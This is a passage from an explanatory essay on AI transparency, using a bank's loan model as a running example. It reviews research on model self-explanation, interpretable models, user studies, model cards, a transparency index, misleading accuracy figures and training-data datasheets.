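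Sceptics have offered more mundane explanations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models an injection makes "yes" more likely, whatever the question. Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 for this with unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no such effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer. A model would pass Lindsey's detection test if it merely noticed something unusual, so Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injections. They still couldn't distinguish the prompts from injections when given a third option, "the text was manipulated". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that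 models notice an anomaly but can't identify the concept.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. Who is right hardly matters for the bank, because even in the favourable result, models noticed an artificial disturbance only one time in five, which doesn't show that they can report why an application failed.

A finding by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, comes closer to what a lender would want. Plunkett's team trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a case, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The reports may draw on stored knowledge of what the model usually does, which would be enough to describe a lending policy but not to show that the model followed it in the applicant's case.

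### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have known for decades that people are unreliable about their own reasons. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson on how people make up explanations of their own behaviour, and later work by Koriat suggesting that people judge their memories by shallow cues such as familiarity. Many people also can't say accurately how they add up numbers. If nobody rejects a loan officer's letter on these grounds, it may seem unfair to reject the model's. Esposito, who sees an explanation as a further communication and not a readout, would presumably agree.

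Singh and colleagues reply that researchers can observe every computation in a language model, whereas psychologists have to infer what happens in people from carefully designed experiments. That is true, but understanding the computations takes more work than observing them, as the hours spent on the sum 36 + 59 show. A bank that rents its model from another company may not be able to observe the computations at all.

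The bank can test the model's reasons without examining its internals, by running it again on the same application with one fact changed and no memory of the first attempt. It can't do that with a loan officer, who will remember the applicant and may want to look consistent. If changing the postcode reverses the refusal and the model's reasons never mention postcode, the bank knows the reasons are incomplete. But a single model may write the reasons for every applicant, so the same omission can mislead all of them.

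A system's account of its decision need not describe every computation, but it should mention whatever changed the outcome. A loan officer who rejected an applicant because of their accent but blamed a missed payment would fail that standard too.

### Is self-report a separate kind of transparency?

Suppose the bank's language model and an unrelated program explain the model's refusal of an applicant in exactly the same words. She learns the same thing from either explanation, and both are true or false on the same grounds. The model's having made the decision is a reason to believe its explanation only if the processing that led to the refusal also shaped the explanation, and somebody has to establish that by rerunning or tracing the model. Self-report is therefore a kind of explanation. Like other explanations, it can make a system transparent to a person for some purpose, but it doesn't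 make the model understandable in itself.

The exception is text that the system runs on. Lyu and colleagues built a system in which a language model translates a question into a program, which an ordinary computer runs to get the answer. The bank could do the same by having a language model write a points table and letting a calculator apply it. Anyone reading the table would see the procedure that decides each application, but not why the language model gave a missed payment 15 points instead of 20.

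## What people learn from seeing a model's structure

The bank could show people the model itself instead of explanations of its decisions. It could print the points table, publish the neural network's weights or give loan officers a screen that displays what happens inside the model. What people learn depends partly on what they see, because a computer system has more than one kind of internal structure.

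### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person might know about a program:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the rules that turn an input into an output.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Being able to read the code is not enough. The person must understand how it brings about the result.
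- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data.

The bank's points table gives 10 points to anyone who has had a bank account for two to nine years. Suppose a programmer wrote "more than two" in the code instead of "two or more". An applicant with exactly two years would get 0 points, and someone who understood the code could discover the mistake, but nobody could from the table alone. If the code were right but the system had loaded the file of another customer with the same name, only a record of that run would show what went wrong.

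Knowing one of these things doesn't guarantee knowing the others. Creel also points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that training produces, and a developer may know only the first. Humphreys had concluded that science must sometimes give up on transparency and treat its models as black boxes. Creel replies that partial transparency is often available and worth having, since it helps people find behaviour the designers neither expected nor wanted.

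This analysis covers only opacity that troubles "skilled and knowledgeable" people. Creel sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or from users' inability to understand the information they receive. The three forms therefore help an auditor decide what to ask the bank for, but they don't predict what an applicant would learn from the same material.

### Publishing the weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model in private as often as they like. Experts can also record its activations, change them to see what happens, or train the model further to change its behavior. Singh and colleagues could not run their introspection test on the Claude models because Anthropic does not release those models' weights.

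A lay reader can learn almost nothing from the weights themselves, and Creel notes that even skilled people may find no reasons in such a system that they can understand. Experts learn by experimenting on the model rather than by reading its weights. With the lender's network, an analyst could set every weight on postcode to zero, rerun the 10,000 held-back loans and count how many decisions changed. An applicant could benefit from this test only if somebody ran it for her and told her the result.

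Weights also don't come with the training data, and they don't prove that the bank used this particular file when it refused her.

### Pricing apartments with a clear or a hidden model

Most people can read a points table but not a large network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested the assumption that seeing a readable model helps people use it well. They ran four experiments in 2021 on 3,800 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They pre-registered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

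The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed amount and adds up the results. It used all eight facts for some people and only bathrooms and floor area for others. Some people saw the amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only a black box and a price. The researchers built the two versions to give the same prices for the ordinary apartments in the study, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

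After practising on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The first ten new apartments were ordinary, but the last two had so many bathrooms for their size that the model priced them much too high. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments, in a study where the average selling price was $1.2 million:

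| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between their own price and the model's | Error in their own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, amounts shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, amounts shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, amounts hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, amounts hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
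| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear two-fact model were by far the best at predicting its output, which is roughly what Lipton meant by simulatability. People who saw all eight amounts were the worst, behind even those who saw none.

Predicting the model better did not help people follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. On the ordinary apartments, participants would have made smaller errors if they had copied the model. Yet those with the clear two-fact model followed it no more closely than those with the eight-fact black box. They said they were more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this made no difference to their prices.

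A clear model made people worse at catching its large errors, though the researchers had expected it to help. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the amounts stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The other unusual apartment was a real one with a known selling price. People with no model estimated that price most accurately, followed by people with a black box and then people with a clear model.

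Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided all the prices by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

### When the harm disappeared

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they had seen the model at all. They then saw its predictions and could revise their prices. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

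weight of advice = |final price − first price| ÷ |model's price − first price|.

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees that the model predicts $1.1 million and settles on $1 million gives the model a weight of 0.5, and adopting the model's price would be a weight of 1. People again gave the clear two-fact model no more weight than the eight-fact black box. But this time, people who saw a clear model were no worse at correcting the prices of the two overpriced apartments.

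The researchers had collected all the first prices in advance because, in a small trial, people with the clear two-fact model began to give first prices close to the model's before seeing its prediction. They had apparently picked up the amounts from earlier apartments. So they learned from the structure to price apartments as the model did, which is a drawback when the model is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons the harm had disappeared. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the earlier experiments, people's guesses at the model's price remained on the screen while they chose their own. A clear model made those guesses more accurate, so when the model overpriced an apartment, the number on the screen was too high. The other reason was information overload. A display of amounts and sums may draw attention away from the apartment,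 but people who had first priced the apartment on their own had already looked at it.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-fact model. Half the participants also saw a message when an apartment was unusual. Their average prices for the one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet were:

| | Amounts shown | Amounts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
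| Message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Without the message, people again did worse with the clear model, even though there was no guess to anchor them. The difference disappeared when they saw the message. The results were similar for an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Anchoring may have contributed in the earlier experiments, but overload fits this result better.

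The harm was modest, about $110,000 on an apartment that people priced at over $1.3 million. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no true price. They could measure only how far people moved away from a prediction that was clearly too high, and people could make that adjustment without understanding why the model had gone wrong. The participants were laypeople doing a single short task, so the experiments can't show what an estate agent would do after a year with the same model.

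### Showing people what a larger system infers

A chatbot's internals are too large to fit on one screen, so a designer has to choose what to show. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) introduces a display for people who create their own chatbots. These people write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "be supportive", and usually find out how the chatbot behaves only by talking to it. The display predicts the chatbot's personality from activity inside the model.

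To measure empathy, for example, they had a small open-weight model answer questions under instructions to be caring and again under instructions to be detached. They averaged the model's internal activations for each set of answers and subtracted the detached average from the caring one. The result is a list of numbers, **b**, that represents a direction from less empathy to more. The score for a new prompt is

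score = (**a** · **b**) ÷ ‖**b**‖,

where **a** is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. The score is high if the prompt pushes the model's activations far in the direction of empathy. After some rescaling, users see a wheel on which stronger traits stick out further.

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people online to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. Judged by the chatbot's trait scores, participants got 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse wrong. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than its scores indicated, and less sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

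Participants made these predictions before seeing the wheel, so the predictions are a reason to want such a display but not evidence that it works. They are also wrong only if the scores are right. When the researchers tested the scores on prompts written to express a trait at five different strengths, the intended strength explained at least 73 per cent of the variation for empathy and four other traits. It explained a little over half for sycophancy and only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Some participants' predictions may have described their chatbots more accurately than the scores did.

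About half the participants then saw the wheel, and they rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. After chatting, they trusted their chatbots more than the other group did (5.60 versus 5.13). But the change in trust since the start of the study did not differ significantly between the groups, so the wheel may not explain the whole gap. The wheel had no detectable effect on how people designed their chatbots. People who saw it wrote 1.64 prompts on average and the others wrote 1.58, and their finished chatbots had similar traits. Those who saw the wheel were also no more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour. Participants predicted the traits only once, so the study can't show whether the wheel corrected their mistakes.

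One participant did get a useful warning from the wheel. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw that neither was prominent on the wheel, and then received false information from the chatbot. Other participants might have noticed more if they'd had more than ten minutes to chat and revise.

Social-media users reacted very differently when West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Impressively Scary*, showed them what real apps were inferring about them. The researchers had found a way to read the output of image-analysis models inside the Instagram and TikTok phone apps. They interviewed 21 adults in the United States and let them try the models on their own faces and surroundings. TikTok's model estimated age and gender whenever the app's camera was open, even with no filter on. Instagram's model scored a picture for more than 500 concepts as soon as the user selected it for a Reel, a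 type of short video, even if the user never posted it.

The participants saw outputs, not weights or code. Of Creel's three forms of transparency, this is closest to run transparency, because people learned when a model ran and what it ran on. Most of them had not known this before. One participant, who sometimes used the phone in the shower, realised that the model could have been analysing images from there too.

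Participants learned much less from Instagram's long list of labels. Nineteen people found it random, and one called it a "drunken mistake". TikTok's age and gender estimates were easier to understand. Ten people preferred TikTok's model overall and seven preferred Instagram's, but many found it creepy that TikTok's ran without their knowledge. The researchers told participants that they did not know what either company did with the results, but many still assumed the companies were collecting the data to make money.

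Two weeks after the last interview, 17 people answered a follow-up survey, and eight of them said they had changed their behaviour. One had blocked TikTok's access to the camera and microphone. Four of the eight had said in the interview that they didn't expect to change. The changes were self-reported, and West and colleagues had no comparison group, so an hour spent discussing privacy with a researcher might have made some people more cautious even without a demonstration.

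### Sleep specialists with and without explanations

Laypeople may get little from seeing inside a model because they can't judge whether the model is right. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested eight sleep specialists on a task from their own work in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. The specialists marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. A neural network suggested where arousals began. In the "black box" condition, the specialists saw only these suggestions. In the "white box" condition, they also saw how confident the network was, the cutoff it used and which signals had mattered most.

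Both conditions used the same network, and a separate method produced its explanations after the fact. Nobody saw a model that was clear in itself, so the name "white box" overstates how transparent the model was.

The specialists either had the network's help from the start or marked the recording alone and then used the network to review their work. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if a person marks every real arousal and nothing else, and falls with each miss or false alarm. They then divided the score of the specialist and network together by the network's own score, to get a relative F1:

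| Help from the network | F1 together | F1 of the network alone | Relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At review, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| At review, suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, relative F1 was about 18 per cent higher with explanations. The gain was 30 per cent when the help came at review, but only 8 per cent and not statistically significant when it came from the start.

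Those percentages make the explanations look more useful than they probably were. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the network happened to do worse on the two recordings that came with explanations. A lower network score raises the ratio. Before dividing by the network's score, the average F1 was about 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without, and when the help came from the start, it was lower with explanations. Kraft and colleagues had a fair reason to use the ratio, since raw scores from different recordings aren't comparable. But they also warn that a high ratio shows how closely people followed the network's suggestions and doesn't guarantee that they were more accurate.

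Whether the specialists were right to follow the network depended on who defined a real arousal. The scores in the table use the hospital's own annotations, the same kind the network was trained on. Against these, the specialists' average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 when they reviewed their work with the network. The researchers also built a second standard that combined the hospital's annotations with the specialists' unaided judgements. Against that standard, the average was 0.57 both before and after the network's help. The specialists had moved closer to the hospital's way of marking arousals without necessarily getting better at finding them.

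The participants preferred having the explanations, rating that version 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 7.4 for the suggestions alone. Their reviews also took longer, with a median of 66 minutes instead of 38. The study required them to engage with the explanations, and they got faster with practice, so the extra time might be smaller in everyday use.

### Why the results differ

People in the studies had different tasks. Seeing a model's structure helps people predict what the model will do, and people with the clear two-fact model did this well. Judging whether the model is right about an apartment requires looking at the apartment. The refused applicant mostly wants to know what the model does, specifically which facts lowered her score, so the apartment results are encouraging for her if the table is short. A loan officer who is supposed to catch mistaken scores is in the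 same position as the people who overlooked the extra bathrooms.

Knowledge of the subject helps less than one might hope. The sleep specialists all had at least four years of experience, yet they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, and on average they could not reliably tell the network's good suggestions from its bad ones, judged by the second standard. But Creel's skilled people are experts in computer systems, and none of these studies tested such people.

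How much people were shown also mattered. Seeing two amounts helped people predict the apartment model's estimates, but seeing eight made them worse at it. People could make sense of two estimates from TikTok but were baffled by 500 labels from Instagram. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, and having users make their own estimate before they see the model's. A bank could do both cheaply, though asking every loan officer for an estimate first would use up some of the time the model was meant to save.

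Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The chatbot wheel looks successful at pleasing users and winning their trust, but not at changing what they build. The social-media demonstration made people warier, and several said they changed their habits, although they still didn't know what the apps did with the results. Trust can therefore rise or fall without much change in understanding. A bank could survey its loan officers to learn whether they liked a new display, but to learn whether it helped, the bank would have to slip in some applications that the model gets wrong.

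The apartment researchers used the model's structure to do something similar. They could see from the amounts that the model would add $350,000 for each extra bathroom however small the apartment was, so they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. Participants with the clear model had the same figure on their screens, but they were trying to price an apartment, while the researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail.

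## What people learn from published test scores

Few people see the inside of a commercial model. People are more likely to come across a developer's document describing how it built the model and how well the model did on tests. According to the third account of transparency, openness about the making, publishing this information makes a system transparent.

Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model works or why it gave an output, and "transparency" for questions about how people designed, tested and governed the system. The bank could therefore be transparent about its neural network even if nobody understood unit 17. It would have to publish where its loan records came from, how it tested the network, who approved it and who deals with complaints.

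### From publication to control

The argument for openness has three steps:

1. If a developer publishes how it made and tested a system, outsiders can see what it did.
2. If outsiders can see this, they can find out whether the system works as it should.
3. If they know that it doesn't, they can hold the developer to account and get the system changed.

Ananny and Crawford (2016) list ten limits of this ideal in *Seeing without knowing*, and some of them count against each step.

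Published material can be hard to search. An organisation that has to share its records can print them all, on hundreds of reams of paper, and leave outsiders to look for the incriminating page. Published material also goes out of date. If a system keeps learning from new data, even its full code, training data and test data describe it only at one moment.

Being able to inspect a system doesn't always let people understand it, either. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system but could not say precisely where the fault was.

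Finally, people who know about a problem may be unable to do anything about it. Exposure works by shaming, and some businesses can tolerate shame. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, who buy and sell personal information and have so far outlasted calls for transparency. The ideal of transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a paper on public registers of government algorithms, takes a similar point from Meijer's review of transparency in public administration, that disclosure can help people hold an organisation to account if somebody can make sense of what it publishes.

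The objection about knowledge is weaker against openness about how a model was made than against looking inside it. People could see that the photo app was failing without knowing why, and a published test on a wide range of faces might have shown the failure earlier. Ananny and Crawford themselves recommend looking at the people and institutions around a system, which is close to what Mittelstadt wants organisations to disclose.

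The objection about power is harder to answer, and evidence from other industries is mixed. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review some of it in *When Life Gives You AI*. Prominent hygiene ratings led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards also changed what healthcare providers did, but some responded by selecting which patients they treated. Diners who see a bad rating can eat somewhere else, but an applicant who is refused a loan has less power over the bank, especially if no other bank will lend to her.

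### Model cards and system cards

In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card, a short document in a standard format, with each trained model. According to Mittelstadt, a card describes the uses the developer intended, how well the model performs, and how its performance changes across demographic and cultural groups. Datasheets do a similar job for datasets. A card for the lender's points table might look like this:

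| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Personal loans |
| Not intended for | Mortgages or business loans |
| Training data | 40,000 of the bank's past loans |
| Test data | 10,000 other past loans from the same bank |
| Test result | 86 per cent of outcomes predicted correctly |
| Results by group | Separate scores by age, sex and region |

Model cards are mainly for people who want to use a model somewhere new. A second bank could see from this card that nobody had tested the table on customers like its own. A careful reader might also notice that all the test loans went to people the first bank had accepted, so the 86 per cent is a poor guide to how the table would do on people that bank used to turn away.

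Other proposals go beyond the model. A FactSheet is a supplier's declaration of a model's purpose, performance, safety, security and origin. The AI Now Institute, a research group, designed an algorithmic impact assessment for public agencies to complete before they buy a system. The Canadian government adapted it for its own purchases.

The leading AI companies kept the idea of publishing test results with each new model, but their documents grew much longer and focused on danger. OpenAI's 2023 "system card" for GPT-4 covered harmful things the model could do and the measures OpenAI had taken against them. Some companies still use the older name, "model card". Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine companies and lists GPT-6 Astra's document at 28,000 words, which would take an average reader about two hours.

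A summary is quicker to read but easier to misunderstand. Free Systems gives GPT-6 Astra 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar games, but according to its summary, the model still left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. Someone who wanted to automate an office and saw only the ARC-AGI-3 score would expect too much.

### What the Transparency Index counts

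*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, on how much they disclose. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

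The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models and the effects of that use.

Companies that published a model's weights weren't always open about how they made it. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

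The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so openness seems to have fallen sharply in a year. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Some of the overall fall may come from the index itself, since the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges. But AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and did not do so in 2025, which a change of indicators doesn't explain.

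The index measures disclosure, not comprehension. Its indicators cover, for example, whether a developer discloses the size of its training data or the risks it considered. A company can earn these points with documents that only specialists can follow. The 2023 and 2024 editions considered whether laypeople could understand a company's description of risks, but the definitions of the five risk indicators for 2025 don't mention this. In every edition, the index team scored the companies' information without testing what readers understood. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also warned that companies can game transparency or use it to give an illusion of progress.

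### When a true score misleads

Suppose a company sells banks a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and its model card gives an accuracy of 95 per cent. The figure is true. Of 10,000 borrowers, 2 per cent will default. The model is right about 95 per cent of the defaulters and 95 per cent of everyone else:

| | Will default | Will repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 190 | 490 | 680 |
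| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 190 + 9,310 = 9,500 of the 10,000 people, or 95 per cent. But only 190 of the 680 people it flags, or 28 per cent, will default. A flagged applicant who hears that the model is 95 per cent accurate may well wrongly conclude that she is almost certain to default.

The reason is that so few borrowers default. There are 49 times as many good borrowers as bad ones, so a 5 per cent error rate among the good ones produces more flags than the bad ones do. In general, the share of flagged borrowers who default is

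*d* × *a* ÷ [*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *b*)],

where *d* is the default rate, *a* is the share of defaulters the model flags and *b* is the share of good borrowers it leaves alone. Here that is 0.019 ÷ 0.068, or 28 per cent. At a lender where 20 per cent of borrowers default, the same model would still be 95 per cent accurate, but 83 per cent of the people it flagged would default.

The score can mislead the bank too. A rule that flags nobody is right about all 9,800 people who repay, so it is 98 per cent accurate but catches no defaulters. A bank that picked the most accurate option would reject the model, which would usually be a mistake. If the bank refuses everyone the model flags, it avoids 190 defaults and loses 490 good loans, so it gains if a default costs more than about 2.6 times what a good loan earns. Most defaults probably do, because the bank can lose much of the sum it lent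 as well as the interest.

The same problem affects the 86 per cent on the card for the points table. If 90 per cent of the borrowers in the test repaid, the bank would have scored 90 per cent by predicting that everyone would repay. Readers can't tell whether 86 per cent is good without knowing what share of borrowers repaid. Publishing the four numbers in the middle of the table above would solve this, since readers can calculate all the other figures from them.

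Scores for large language models can also mislead if the training data contained some of the test questions, because the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model saw 300 of them in training and gets all of those right. If it gets 60 per cent of the other 700 right, its score is 72 per cent, although 60 per cent is the better guide to how it will do on new questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

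### Telling people about a model's limits

Experiments have tested whether people use this kind of information when it is simple and true. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach found in 2019 that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar work and concludes that what people see often outweighs what they are told.

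Ventura and colleagues then tested whether telling people about a model's limitations helps. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom and introduced them to a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Everyone learned the model's overall accuracy in everyday terms, but the rest of the introduction differed between five groups:

- One group saw no examples of the model's predictions.
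- One saw two examples in which the model was confident.
- One saw two examples in which it was unconfident.
- One saw an example of each.
- The limitation group also saw an example of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

Each person then judged 15 predictions. For each, they saw the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the model. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the model's real performance. Ideally, people would trust the model about as much as its performance deserved.

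The examples made no reliable difference, whether they showed the model at its most or least confident. The warning about limitations produced differences that Ventura and colleagues call inconsistent. The limitation group differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for factors such as how trusting people were to begin with. Yet answers to check questions suggest that people had taken in the warning.

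People's judgement also did not improve over the 15 predictions. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of predictions, and the model did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's trust was from the model's real performance, while the introduction added about 3 per cent.

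I think this comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. Most of the measures of real performance changed with the set, so the gap between trust and performance would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. The effects of the set and the introduction on the trust ratings themselves were both small and nearly equal. The set explained 6.4 per cent of the variation, and the introduction added 5.4 per cent.

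The ratings may also have been too crude to show whether people had learned anything specific. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were strongly correlated, between 0.87 and 0.93, so people may have formed one overall impression of each prediction and reported it three times.

### Choosing a system by its score

The participants in that study had no choice of model, but Erlei and colleagues gave 330 people a choice to find out whether disclosure affects which AI systems people use and how often. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a patch of skin was cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for every correct answer and learned the result straight away.

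Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and nobody was told how many. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw a label giving each system's accuracy in earlier tests. The good systems all had labels showing about 90 per cent, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing because of flaws in their data. The other bad systems had labels showing about 65 per cent.

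An imperfect label like this should still be useful. The first three columns below follow from the design, and the last compares people who saw the accuracy labels with people who didn't:

| Bad systems out of ten | Correct if a person picks any system | Correct if a person picks one labelled about 90% | Extra correct answers per ten decisions among people who saw labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 |
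| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Labels helped because they made people better at avoiding bad systems when handing decisions over. They did not significantly change how often people handed decisions over. People with labels did about as well with six bad systems as people without labels did with three.

People were much worse at judging when to use AI at all. From earlier studies, the researchers expected participants to get about 55 per cent right on their own. With nine bad systems, even someone who chose only systems with high labels would do worse than that, so the best policy was never to use the AI. Yet participants handed over a third of their decisions, counting those with and without labels together. With three bad systems, they should have handed over nearly all their decisions, but they handed over only about 60 per cent. Participants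 without labels could have learned from their results how common bad systems were, but their estimates hardly improved over the 30 rounds.

Another 30 people faced nine bad systems but saw the quality of each system's data as well as its accuracy. They could identify the one good system every time, and should have used it for every decision unless they expected to be right more than 90 per cent of the time themselves. They handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions. They still got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names, but Erlei and colleagues estimate that delegating too little lost each person about 147 coins, or roughly five correct answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or a lingering distrust of AI might explain this, but the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

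The experiment probably makes labels look more useful than they would be in a real market. All three tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time, but the bad systems were right only 15 per cent of the time. Real products are likely to differ less in accuracy, so people would gain less by avoiding the worse ones.

A bank that buys a model from an outside company is in much the same position as these participants, and published scores could help it avoid a bad model. But the applicant can't choose the model that assesses her. Even if every bank published its model's accuracy, she would benefit only if she could apply to a bank with a more accurate one, and that model might refuse her too.

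## What people learn from disclosure of training data

Test scores show how well a model did but not why. People often look for the reasons in the training data, which seems to be the most readable part of an AI system. A loan officer can't interpret the 14,301 weights in the lender's network but can read the bank's files on past loans, each of which describes a borrower's job, debts and outcome. A chatbot's training data is largely text that people wrote for other people. Mei and colleagues point out that the behaviour of machine-learning systems fundamentally follows from their training data. People may therefore assume that anyone who knows the data knows roughly what the model will do.

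### Between the data and the model

Suppose the bank trains a model to imitate its loan officers. Its records contain their decisions on 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from self-employed people. The officers approved 300 of those 1,000, so someone reading the records might expect the model to approve about 30 per cent of self-employed applicants. But the developer changes the data before training:

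| What the developer does | Self-employed cases | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects all the applications | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Drops applications without payslips | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Counts each decision from the last two years three times | 600 | 360 | 60% |

The last row assumes that 100 of the remaining 400 decisions are recent and that officers approved 80 of those. The model now learns from data in which self-employed people get loans twice as often as they did in the original records. Neither change is dishonest, since the bank's software may be unable to process an application without payslips, and recent decisions are a better guide to current policy.

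The records also leave out everyone who went to another lender. The bank might later train the model further on a few hundred cases that its strictest managers picked, which could bring the approval rate back down.

Later training strongly affects how chatbots answer. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes how human reviewers judge several responses to the same prompt for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and how their judgements gradually change the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes filters that reduce personal and harmful material in the data, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Someone who had read every web page in the data still wouldn't know what the filters removed or which answers the reviewers preferred.

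Developers may not know everything about their own data either. According to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024), information about where data came from and how people may use it often gets lost when developers combine datasets.

### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics manufacturers, who document their components in detail. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* lists what a datasheet covers: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, its intended uses, and who distributes and maintains it.

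A good datasheet for the bank's records would mention the 600 applications from self-employed people that the developer dropped. The loan officers would probably never read it. Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for model builders, who need to know whether a dataset suits their purpose. Mei and colleagues think users benefit indirectly, because developers who know their data can describe their systems more honestly, but only if rules or norms push them to.

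Datasheets began as a voluntary practice. Anik and Bunt reported in *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021) that many researchers had begun to publish them with their datasets. A company that keeps its dataset secret has less reason to publish a datasheet.

### Summaries that the law requires

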